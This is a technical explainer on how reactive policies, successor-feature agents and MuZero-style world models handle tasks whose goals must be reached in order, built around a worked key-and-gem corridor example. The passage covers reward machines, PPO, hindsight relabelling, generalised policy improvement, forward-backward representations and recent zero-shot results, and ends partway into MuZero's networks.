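# Successor features, world models and reactive policies in agents that reach goals in sequence

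## Reaching goals in order, and how a reactive policy does it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many of the tasks that researchers set have steps that must be done in order, such as fetching a key and then taking a gem, or picking up coffee and then bringing it to the office. An agent can handle such a task with a reactive policy, which maps each situation directly to an action. It can also store long-run predictions of what it will encounter, known as successor features, and use them to score its options. Or it can hold a world model, which represents what each action does, and search through that model before it moves, as the game-playing program MuZero does. Agents of all three kinds may make exactly the same moves, so it takes some work to find out what a trained agent has in effect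 learned.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action (the transition function, or dynamics), and a reward for each transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the future depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent cannot control the dynamics, but it does control its policy, a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

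Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1, usually written γ, so later rewards count for less than earlier ones. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations of this factor. The agent may care more about rewards that come soon. The episode may instead have a fixed chance of ending at each step, so a distant reward might never arrive. Or discounting may only serve to make learning less noisy, which best fits the practice of evaluating trained agents without a discount.

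For example, an agent starts at cell 0 of a seven-cell corridor and can step left or right. It picks up a key by entering a cell that has one. Its only reward is 1 for reaching the gem with a key, which ends the episode.

| −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | | start | | | key | gem |

The nearest key is on the left, two steps away. Fetching it and walking back to the gem takes 8 steps, so with a discount of 0.9 per step the reward is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Going right is better, even though that key is farther away, because it takes only 4 steps, three to the key and one more to the gem, which makes the reward worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66.

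The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. The policy that comes afterwards matters. At cell 0, a first step to the left is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53 if the agent then turns round and makes for the right-hand key, and only 0.43 if it carries on to the left-hand one. The Q-values of the best possible policy obey a consistency rule, the Bellman optimality equation. In the corridor's way of counting it reads

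Q(s, a) = γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ open to the agent there. (Jensen leaves the reward for the first action undiscounted. That would raise every corridor figure by a factor of 1/0.9 and reverse no comparison.)

An agent that has learned Q-values needs no transition function to act, because it takes the action with the largest Q-value in its current state. Jensen contrasts this with an agent that stores only how good each state is, which needs at least a one-step model to work out where each action leads. Learning Q-values does not require a model either. After every step, Q-learning moves the Q-value of the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted largest Q-value in the next state, so experience takes the place of the transition probabilities.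 Picking the largest of a few stored values still counts as reactive behaviour, because the agent predicts no futures when it acts. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model in the narrow sense as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, and a reactive agent has neither as a separate part.

### Why order calls for memory

The Markov assumption fails when the order of events matters. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small office world in which the agent must get coffee and then deliver it to the office. The agent earns 1 for reaching the office only if it has the coffee, so its position alone does not determine the reward. Position does not determine the right action either, because on a square between the coffee machine and the office, the agent should walk towards the machine before it has the coffee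 and towards the office afterwards.

Their remedy is a small automaton, the reward machine, that runs alongside the environment. It starts in state u₀, moves to u₁ when the agent gets the coffee, and gives a reward when the agent reaches the office while the machine is in u₁. At each step, the agent's position changes from s to s′ by the ordinary dynamics, and the machine's state changes from u to u′ by a fixed table of events. The pair of position and machine state is Markov again. Any policy over such pairs receives the same expected discounted reward in the enlarged MDP as in the original task, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. Because the machine has finitely many states, it cannot express a reward that depends on an open-ended count, such as how often the agent has visited a place.

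Tracking progress can also require more than counting completed subgoals. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent must find equipment, then platinum or gold, and then reach a marketplace. The reward is 1.1 for platinum, 1 for gold, and 0 if the agent violates the order. The reward machine therefore needs separate states for "has platinum" and "has gold", although both are equally far along the sequence.

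The full state in the corridor is the agent's cell and whether it holds a key, but not every policy needs to track the key. An agent that fetches the nearest key crosses cell 0 twice, first leftwards without a key and then rightwards with one, so it must tell the two visits apart. An agent following the better policy steps right in every cell and picks up a key on the way, so it does not need to know whether it has one. Without the right-hand key, even the best policy must distinguish the two visits, and the agent can earn at most 0.43.

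If the input does not include the agent's progress through the goals, the agent has to store that progress in its own memory.

### Training by policy gradient and by relabelled goals

In most current work, the policy is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's weights directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced one such method, PPO, which is used in many experiments on trained agents. Several copies of the agent act for a fixed number of steps. For each action taken, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a learned value function predicted for that state. It then makes several passes over the data, adjusting the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions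 with a negative advantage become less probable, before collecting a fresh batch. The basic gradient estimate is the average, over the batch, of the gradient of log π(a | s) multiplied by the advantage, where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has learned to go to the nearest key but still takes a random step now and then. Its value function estimates the return from the start at about 0.43. In one episode, a random first step takes it right, to cell 1. The right-hand key is now nearer, so the agent goes to that one and finishes in four steps in total, for a return of 0.66. The first step has an advantage of about 0.23, so PPO makes it more probable. The next three steps have an advantage near zero, because the agent would have taken them from cell 1 anyway. Over many rounds, these updates teach the agent to pass up the near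 key without using a transition function or comparing two routes.

PPO's particular contribution is to discourage large changes to the policy in each round. It weights the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and it stops crediting improvement once the ratio leaves a band around 1. If the step to the right had a probability of 0.10 and the band is 20 per cent wide on each side, raising the probability beyond 0.12 brings no further gain in that round. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues report an average of 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no limit.

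Methods of this kind need some rewarded episodes to learn from, and on a long task the agent may never get one by chance. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. For n above 40, a standard algorithm will practically never reach the target, so every episode gets the same low total reward.

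Their solution starts from a goal-conditioned agent, which receives the goal as an input and trains on many goals. After each episode, the algorithm stores every transition with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal the agent did reach, such as the final state, and recomputes the reward to match. An episode in the corridor that aimed for cell 4 but ended at cell −2 can therefore still teach the agent how to reach cell −2. On the bit strings, a standard Q-learning network succeeded only up to n = 13 without this relabelling, but up to n = 50 with it. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) reports a similar benefit for policy-gradient training on strings of 16 bits, where hindsight made learning stable and efficient. With 8 bits, it reports excellent policies even without hindsight.

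Relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. A step from cell 0 to cell −1 happened, whatever the agent was aiming for. Training therefore relies on the dynamics staying the same across goals, without storing them explicitly. Hindsight experience replay in its original form needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose, and a way to compute, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies.

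### The chaining problem

An easy way to reach goals in order is to give a goal-conditioned policy each subgoal once it has reached the previous one, but this can make the route longer than necessary. In the corridor, when the only goal is "hold a key", the policy correctly goes to the left-hand key, which has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0.9³ = 0.73 for the other key. When the goal then switches to the gem, the agent is six steps away from it, but would have been only one step away if it had taken the other key.

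In the corridor this wastes time, but elsewhere it can make the whole task fail. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (Chenu, Serris and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated car that must pass through a series of points in a maze. Each goal specifies the car's position but not its heading, so a car that reaches the first point facing a wall may be unable to avoid a crash on the way to the second. The paper divides the states that satisfy a goal into valid ones, from which the car can still reach the next goal, and invalid ones. The usual goal-conditioned training cannot distinguish the two, because it treats arrival as the end of the episode and counts no later reward.

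Their remedy, an algorithm named DCIL-II, adds the index of the current goal to the state and continues the episode after a goal is reached. Reaching goal i now brings a reward of 1 plus the discounted value of the resulting state with goal i + 1 as the current goal. Valid states therefore have higher values than invalid ones, and the policy learns to reach them. If the corridor also gave a reward of 1 for the first key, the left-hand route would be worth 0.81 + 0.43 = 1.24 and the right-hand route 0.73 + 0.66 = 1.39, so the agent would go right. The fix depends on the discount factor, because with γ below about 0.65 the early reward for the near key outweighs everything later and the agent would turn left again.

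Relabelling makes the index essential. Two episodes may pass through the same state on the way to different points in the sequence. After relabelling, they have the same artificial goal in that state but different next goals. Without the index, the algorithm would push the same stored value towards two different targets. When Chenu and colleagues removed the index and treated each goal as terminal again, the value of the second goal no longer propagated back to the first.

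DCIL-II learns one fixed sequence, taken from a single demonstration. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) extends the idea to arbitrary sequences by giving the policy both the current goal and a later one as input. It compares three agents with the same underlying algorithm and settings. One receives the current and the next goal, one only the current goal, and one only the final goal. The table shows the average share of evaluation goals reached at the end of training, over 50 runs.

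| Task | Current and next goal | Current goal only | Final goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a hallway | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Fast ball in a maze | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Cart with a balanced pole | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Walking humanoid | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent that is given only the current goal fails where the manner of arrival matters most. The car hits walls, and the humanoid reaches its first point in a stride too wide to continue from. On the cart, the agent learns faster than the two-goal agent, reaching 99 per cent success after about 24,000 steps against 53,000. However, it slows down before every intermediate point as though it had to stop, which the success rate does not show, and its return is 307 against 407. In the maze, it arrives at its goals too fast to turn, bounces off the walls and needs 510 steps, compared with 335 for the two-goal agent.

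Giving the agent a more distant goal as input did not help further. Serris and colleagues also trained an agent on the current and final goals, which in theory lets it prepare for the whole sequence, but it never succeeded with the humanoid. In the hallway, its value estimates were further from the returns it earned than the two-goal agent's were. It seems the agent failed to learn to carry reward back over many goals, which a better learning method might fix. An expert planner supplied the intermediate goals in all these experiments, so part of the foresight came from outside the trained network.

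### What success leaves open

Adding extra goals to the input changes what the policy receives, and letting reward flow back between subgoals changes what training reinforces. Neither lets the agent look ahead while it acts. Yet a reactive policy trained on the whole corridor, with reward only at the gem, can learn to go right if it explores enough to try going that way. A table of 14 entries, one for each cell with and without a key, would be enough to represent such a policy, as would the single rule "step right".

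An agent with successor features could make the same four moves because its stored predictions favour the right-hand route, and a MuZero-style agent could make them because its search selected that route. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell these agents apart. The reactive agent passes up a near key for a better one because PPO reinforced a few lucky steps, although the behaviour looks like planning. More tests on the training tasks do not help much, because training shaped the policy for those tasks.

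Recurrent networks make the classification even harder, because they pass an internal state from each step to the next, so their actions can depend on everything they have observed so far. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) used PPO to train several kinds of network on a grid with an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends the agent back, but the path does not move, so the agent has to remember what earlier attempts revealed. With a bonus for visiting new places, a network without memory solved none of the episodes, a GRU (a standard recurrent design) solved 18 per cent, and a newer design called GatedDeltaNet solved 63 per cent. Without the bonus, they solved 6, 14 and 17 per cent, so the better memory made a large difference only when the agent explored enough to have something to remember.

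This is good evidence that the internal state carries information about the past, but it doesn't show whether the network also predicts anything about the future. In principle it could, because the same weights act on the internal state at every step, and over several steps they might build up and revise an estimate of where different routes lead. Such a network would be model-free in its training, because nobody built it to learn a model, but it would still plan in the ordinary sense of predicting and comparing consequences before it acts. Researchers have looked for this kind of planning in recurrent networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

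### Extracted, represented, used

The phrase "the agent has a world model" can refer to three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an observer can extract information about the dynamics from the agent's choices or stored values. This is easy with a goal-conditioned agent trained by relabelling in the corridor. At cell 0, with cell 1 as the goal, its Q-values are 0.9 for a step right and 0.73 for a step left. The observer can infer that a step right leads from 0 to 1, and could map the whole corridor by checking the Q-values for other cells and goals. But the observer assembles that map, and the agent may never combine those facts in a single computation.

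An agent represents the information if its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, contain it. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. Suppose a network is trained on many corridors with the keys in different places, and a probe is trained to predict from its activations, while the agent is at cell 0, whether a step into cell 3 will yield a key. If the probe does well on corridors it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the network. But it might be a by-product of processing the input that no later computation uses.

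The strongest of the three claims is that the agent uses the information to choose its actions, and testing it requires an intervention. A researcher overwrites the activations so that they indicate no key at cell 3, but leaves the corridor and the network's input unchanged. If the agent's choice depends on that information, it should now turn left at cell 0. An agent that still walks right was not relying on the information, however well the probe could read it. Turning left would not prove that the agent plans, since a reactive policy could contain a learned link from "no key at 3" to "go left" without working out where either route leads.

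## How successor-feature agents work

For each policy it knows, an agent with successor features stores a summary of what it expects to encounter if it follows that policy from now on. This differs from a reactive policy, which stores what to do. The summary doesn't include rewards, so the agent can apply new rewards to it and immediately find out how well each policy would do. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) contrast these summaries with a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, given enough computing time. Successor features are quick to use because they are already stored, but they are little help when a task requires a prediction the agent hasn't stored, which is often the case when goals must be reached in order.

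### The successor representation

Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993 for problems with a finite number of states. Fix a policy, and let P be the table of one-step probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under it. The successor representation M gives, for each pair of states, the expected discounted number of visits to the second when starting from the first. A visit now counts as 1, a visit one step from now as γ, a visit two steps from now as γ², and so on, which gives

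M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. For the corridor with a discount of 0.9, these are the entries for an agent in cell 0 under two simple policies:

| Policy | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Always left | 8.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entry of 8.1 is so large because an agent that keeps stepping left hits the wall and stays in cell −2, so its visits there add up (0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + …). If the agent goes right, it picks up the key at cell 3, and the episode ends at the gem.

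To value a policy, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward in that state and adds up the results. With a reward of 1 at the gem, "always right" is worth 0.66, as before. If the reward moved to cell 2, the same row would give 0.81 without any new learning.

The agent doesn't need a transition function to learn M. After a step from s to s′, it moves its row for s slightly towards a target, which is 1 for s itself plus γ times its current row for s′. This is the same kind of correction as in Q-learning, with visits in place of rewards. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state, which divides the entries for the cells ahead by 0.9.)

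Carvalho and colleagues describe M as a compilation of the transition matrix that discards the individual transitions. The 0.66 for cell 4 shows that the agent will get there and how soon, but not by what route. An observer with the complete, exact table could calculate P from it, but the agent doesn't do this when it acts. M also depends on the policy, so the row for "always right" is no use to an agent trying to reach cell −2.

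### From states to features

A table of all pairs of states grows with the square of their number, which rules it out for an agent that sees camera images. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore predicts features instead of states. Features are a short list of numbers φ(s) that describe what might matter about a state, and the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of them, r = φ · w. The successor features ψ of a policy π are the expected discounted sum of future features, and they obey the recursion

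ψ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ψ(s′, π(s′)).

The original version attaches features to transitions, but here they are attached to states so that they are counted as in the corridor example. Since the weights are the same at every time step, they can move outside the sum, which gives Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. Evaluating an old policy on a new task then takes one multiplication per feature.

Suppose the corridor agent has two features, being in cell −2 and being at the gem with a key. From cell 0, the successor features are (0, 0.66) for "always right" and (8.1, 0) for "always left". When only the gem counts, the weights are (0, 1), so going right is worth 0.66 and going left is worth 0. If each step spent in cell −2 also earned 0.05, going left would be worth 0.41, still less than 0.66. At 0.1 per step it would be worth 0.81, and the agent would switch to "always left" without further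 learning.

*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) points out that the weighted-sum assumption can always be satisfied for a single task, because the reward itself can serve as a feature. It is harder to find a short list of features that also covers tasks the agent has not yet encountered.

### Combining stored policies

The best policy for a new set of weights may be none of those the agent has stored. Generalised policy improvement (GPI), from the same 2016 paper, builds a new one out of them. In state s, the agent takes the action a with the largest value of

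max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w,

where i runs over the stored policies. For each action, it works out how well it would do if it took that action and then followed one stored policy for good. It repeats the calculation in the next state, where a different stored policy may come out on top.

*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a commuter who knows three routes to the office. One goes through café A, one through café B, and a third through a park, then café A, then café B. On a day when coffee and food both matter, the best route goes straight to café A, then to café B, then to the office, and it isn't one of the three. At home, GPI picks the café A route. At café A, the rest of the park route is worth more, so GPI switches to it.

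If the successor features are exact, GPI does at least as well in every state as the best stored policy. Taking the best first action and then following the best stored policy cannot be worse than following that policy from the start, and the same argument applies again at every later step. A second result limits how far GPI can fall short of the optimum. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, derive a more general bound, which for unchanged dynamics reduces to

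Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min ‖w − wᵢ‖ + ‖w‖ · ρ ).

Here Q* is the value under the optimal policy and Q the value under GPI, wᵢ are the weights of the tasks for which the stored policies are optimal, φ_max is the maximum length of a feature vector, and ρ is the largest error in the learned successor features. The bound implies that an agent should do well on a task very similar to one it has already solved. With a discount of 0.9 the leading factor is 20, so in the corridor, where the gem is worth 1, the new weights must be within 0.05 of a stored task's weights for the bound to guarantee anything.

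GPI often performs better than the bound guarantees. Barreto and colleagues trained one policy to seek coffee and another to seek food in a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects, then gave the agent a task that rewarded coffee and penalised food. The agent had never learned to avoid anything, but it performed reasonably from the first step. A Q-learning agent trained on the new task started far behind and needed long training to overtake the GPI agent.

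### One representation for many policies

Storing separate successor features for every policy becomes unwieldy as the number of policies grows. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) instead train a single network ψ(s, a, z), where z identifies the policy, typically by the weights of the task it is best for. Given new weights w, the agent can set z = w and use the network to predict the successor features of a policy it never trained. It can also apply GPI to a set of policies, so that a poor prediction for the new policy does less harm.

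The features themselves still have to come from somewhere. Forward-backward representations, introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), learn them along with the predictions. They start from the successor measure, which extends Dayan's table to continuous spaces by counting visits to regions rather than to exact states. The method approximates this measure as a product,

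M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′),

where F and B are vectors of d numbers each, and ρ(s′) is now the frequency of s′ in the training data. The forward part F describes where policy z leads from here. The backward part B describes how s′ can be reached.

The product makes it possible to turn a reward into a policy directly. The Q-value of policy z is the sum of M(s, a, s′) · r(s′) over all s′. Since F does not depend on s′, it can move outside the sum, which leaves

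Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = Σ ρ(s′) · B(s′) · r(s′).

The task vector z_r is the average, over the data, of B multiplied by the reward. The method defines policy z as the one that always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. If the agent sets z to z_r, its policy picks the action with the largest Q-value under that same policy, which is the condition for being optimal. If the product of F and B is exact for every z, they contain an optimal policy for every possible reward.

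Predictions are unlikely to be exact with only d numbers per state. In *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026) cite several recent findings that such a compact global structure is hard to learn, and suggest that these predictions may be most reliable over short distances.

Training uses recorded transitions and no rewards. The algorithm draws a transition and a random z, then adjusts F and B so that the visits they predict from the current state match the immediate visit plus the discounted visits they predict from the next state. It alternates these updates with policy updates. A penalty keeps the components of B uncorrelated and at a fixed scale.

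When a task arrives, the agent receives a sample of states with their rewards. With ordinary successor features, it finds w by least-squares regression:

w = (average of φφᵀ)⁻¹ · (average of φ · r).

With forward-backward representations, the agent only averages B · r. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) rescales B into a set of features to show that this amounts to the same regression. The agent can then act without further training or search.

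Researchers call this setting zero-shot reinforcement learning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) defines it to exclude planning with a world model. The paper places searches through stored policies in a grey area because the computation required grows with the number of policies. GPI also falls in this grey area, since it compares the consequences of different actions when choosing one, but looks those consequences up instead of working them out.

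### A sequence that no stored policy completes

In the original corridor, GPI with "always left" and "always right" solves the task, since "always right" passes the key on the way to the gem. Now remove the key at cell 3. The best route from cell 0 is now the one through the left-hand key, worth 0.43. These are the values that GPI compares:

| Cell | First step | Then always left | Then always right |
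|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | right | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | left | 0 | 0.48 |
| −1 | right | 0 | 0 |

At cell 0, every option has a value of zero. Under "always left", the agent gets the key but then stays at the wall, while under "always right" it reaches the gem without the key. At cell −1, one step left gets the key, and "always right" then completes the task in seven steps total, for a value of 0.9⁷ = 0.48. The agent has every skill it needs, but GPI evaluates only one free action followed by a stored policy. To find the solution from cell 0, it would have to evaluate following one policy for two steps and then switching to the other.

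An agent that breaks ties at random will eventually enter cell −1 and finish from there, but a small reward elsewhere is enough to prevent this. If each step spent in cell 4 without a key earned 0.01, going right from cell 0 would be worth about 0.07, and the agent would walk to cell 4 and stay there, giving up 0.43. The performance guarantees still hold, because no stored policy would have earned more.

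Barreto and colleagues note the same limit in the commuting example. Their agent would never go from café A to café B unless one of its stored policies already connected them in that order. With GPI, the agent can switch policies along the way, but each switch must look worthwhile from its current position.

How well GPI works therefore depends heavily on which policies the agent has stored. Suppose it also stored a policy that steps left or right at random. This policy occasionally fetches the key and then finds the gem, so its value from cell 0 is 0.056 after a step left and 0.023 after a step right. GPI would go left, and at cell −1 it would switch to the much better option worth 0.48. This only works while the differences in value are large enough to learn, and every additional leg shrinks them. From cell −2 with the key in hand, the random walk is worth about 0.10, compared with 0.53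 for walking straight to the gem.

### Ways to handle sequences

One remedy is to store a policy for the whole sequence. "Left until you have the key, then right" has a value of 0.43 at cell 0, and GPI would choose it. As with a reactive policy, the state must include the agent's progress. The features must include it too, because no weighted sum of features of the agent's position alone can reward the gem only when the agent has a key. Including progress in the state is not enough by itself. In the failed example, the state showed whether the agent had a key, but neither stored policy used this information. Storing a policy for every sequence also becomes harder as subgoals are added, since five subgoals can come in 120 orders.

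Another approach keeps the simple policies and plans over them. A reward machine specifies which event must come next, and the successor predictions give the discount that each stored policy accumulates before causing that event. In the corridor, "always left" reaches the key with a discount of 0.81, and "always right" goes from there to the gem with a discount of 0.53, so the plan has a value of 0.81 × 0.53 = 0.43. With more subgoals, the agent searches over whole policies, working backwards from the last subgoal and recording the best policy for each stage and starting point. This also solves the chaining problem if there is a separate policy for each key. With both keys in place, the plan through the right-hand key has a value of 0.73 × 0.9 = 0.66, so the agent skips the nearer key. However, someone has to supply the reward machine, and the calculation would be much larger if a policy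 could end in many different places.

With the option keyboard, which Carvalho and colleagues list as a way of chaining policies, the agent learns to choose the stages. A second controller outputs a set of weights, GPI uses them to select actions for a while, and then the controller outputs new ones. In the corridor, the controller could learn to value cell −2 until the agent has the key, and then to value the gem. The foresight then comes from the controller, which needs its own training and may itself be purely reactive.

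Switching successor measures, from Stojanovic and Proutiere, make it possible to calculate the effect of a change of policy from predictions the agent already has. Suppose the agent follows one policy until it reaches a subgoal w and a second policy from then on. The expected discounted visits to a state s′ are

M_switch(s, s′) = M₁(s, s′) + [M₁(s, w) / M₁(w, w)] · [M₂(w, s′) − M₁(w, s′)],

where M₁ and M₂ are the successor measures of the two policies. The fraction is the expected discount at the moment the agent first arrives at w. For the corridor with one key, let w be cell −2 with the key in hand, and let the agent change there from "always left" to "always right". The fraction is 8.1/10 = 0.81, since an agent already standing at the left-hand wall would collect 10 discounted visits. From w, "always right" reaches the gem with a value of 0.53 and "always left" never does. The result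 is 0.81 × 0.53 = 0.43, the correct value at cell 0, where GPI found only zeros.

The algorithm FBπ-Switch puts this into practice. It learns forward-backward representations from recorded data, then trains a high-level policy to pick subgoals for which switching helps and a low-level policy to pursue them. The test environment is AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a given place in a maze. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes. HIQL is an earlier method designed for goal reaching, with subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead.

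| Maze | Standard forward-backward | FBπ-Switch, no subgoals | FBπ-Switch | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 47 | 70 | 87 | 93 |
| Large | 21 | 37 | 66 | 73 |
| Teleport | 25 | 29 | 40 | 42 |
| Giant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Subgoals clearly help in the first three mazes, but part of the advantage over the standard method comes from how FBπ-Switch trains its representation and its low-level policy. Adding subgoals to the standard method brought almost no improvement in the medium and large mazes (50 and 20 per cent success) and lowered success in the teleport maze to 13 per cent. When Stojanovic and Proutiere gave the same subgoals to the low-level policy of FBπ-Switch, success in the large maze rose by 90 per cent, so the subgoals did not cause the standard method's poor results.

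The task in these experiments is also easier than reaching goals in sequence, because the robot has one destination and loses nothing by skipping a subgoal on the way. The method's lookahead covers a single switch. The authors leave plans with several subgoals to future work, and they expect errors to accumulate over the course of such plans.

### Missing features, tasks and data

When a reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the regression returns the closest weighted sum. If the corridor agent's only features are cell −2 and the gem with a key, and the reward moves to cell 2, the best-fitting weights are (0, 0), so the agent gives every action a value of zero. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees are possible even for tasks outside the span of the features, but they help little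 here because the features miss the reward completely.

When a network learns the features φ from pixels, it can satisfy the recursion for ψ perfectly by setting both φ and ψ to zero everywhere, because the recursion only requires successive predictions to agree with each other. This is the extreme form of representation collapse, in which the features no longer distinguish between states. A second training target, such as predicting observed rewards from the features, can prevent it. The penalty on B serves a similar purpose in forward-backward training, and *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) keeps it in a simplified version of the method. Nikulski and colleagues avoid the problem by supplying the features in advance, so their results do not show whether an agent could learn them.

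The choice of training tasks also affects performance. Most methods draw task vectors at random from all directions, although the behaviours that are physically possible differ in only a few of them. Bendib and colleagues prove that the average variance in return between policies is the total variance of their feature sums divided by the number of features. If the total variance is 3, the average is 0.06 with 50 features and 0.03 with 100, so adding features can make good and bad policies harder to tell apart. They instead take stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features along each one, and use the direction of the sum as a training task. This improved zero-shot performance by an average of 20 per cent across several environments and methods.

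Recorded data can also lack some actions entirely. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward action from a dataset and tried to learn policies for reaching two different goals. The forward-backward agent overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal. A version that lowers its value estimates for such actions reached both. Noisy inputs instead make the agent misidentify its state if they go into F, or the task if they go into B.

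All of these predictions also assume fixed dynamics, so a blocked route can invalidate many of them at once. Nikulski and colleagues address this by also giving the network a description of the dynamics. They train it on a 3 × 4 grid where moves sometimes slip sideways, using two slip rates and two step costs, and test it on hundreds of combinations in between. It chooses the optimal action in 93.6 per cent of states on average, against 86.7 per cent for universal successor features trained on the same four settings. The older method was most accurate near the average slip rate, as if it had learned a single average of the dynamics it trained on. Both agents received the true reward weights, and the new one also received the true slip rate, so the comparison doesn't test whether an agent can discover that the world has changed. Even with the true slip rate, the new method is exact only for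 the first step under changed dynamics, because its predictions for later steps still come from the dynamics it trained on.

### Recent results

Much current work aims to build behavioural foundation models, agents that are pretrained on large amounts of behaviour and can then take on new tasks immediately. Di Ventura and colleagues describe zero-shot reinforcement learning as a candidate method for training them. One line of work extends forward-backward representations with data from expert demonstrations.

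*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the broadest recent comparisons. Its method predicts how an action changes future visits relative to the average action in the same state. It learns these predictions only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward, an approach taken from the simplified forward-backward method. TD-JEPA, another 2026 method, learns by predicting its own future internal features. The table shows how much of the gap between the data-collecting policy and the optimal policy each method closed. A score of 1 is optimal, and a negative score means the method did worse than the data-collecting policy.

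| Environment | Rewards | TD-JEPA | Forward-backward | SUAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | in-distribution | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Grid world | held-out | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Four rooms | in-distribution | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Four rooms | held-out | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Taxi | in-distribution | −0.04 | −0.23 | 0.26 |
| Taxi | held-out | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The TD-JEPA and forward-backward figures come from a competitor's experiments, and the developers of those two methods might have got better results. No method is best on every continuous-control task either. On a simulated walker, an older method called ICVF had an average return of 619, compared with 445 for SUAF, 400 for forward-backward and 316 for TD-JEPA. When a robot arm had to move a cube, HILP, which learns features whose distances match travel times, succeeded in 30 per cent of episodes, compared with 21 per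 cent for SUAF, 8 for TD-JEPA and 2 for forward-backward.

Taxi is the environment closest to a sequential goal, because the agent has to pick up a passenger and then deliver them. All three methods do worst there, and even SUAF closes less than a third of the gap. The corridor example may explain SUAF's low score. Improving once on a data-collecting policy works like GPI with only that policy stored. If the policy rarely completes a delivery, the difference in value between a good first move and a bad one will be very small, as it was for the random walker looking for a key.

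## How MuZero-style world models work

An agent using GPI could not reach the left-hand key in the one-key corridor because GPI evaluates only one free action followed by a stored policy. An agent with a world model can estimate the outcome of action sequences it has never tried. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which builds on AlphaZero. Both run the same kind of search, but AlphaZero has the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in, while MuZero has to learn what its moves do from the games it plays.

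### Three networks

The representation network h turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state s₀. In Atari video games, its input is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. In chess, it is the last 100 positions, because predicting draws requires that much history. The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network f takes any hidden state and outputs a policy p and an estimated value v. With k counting imagined steps,

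s₀ = h(observations), (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ), (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

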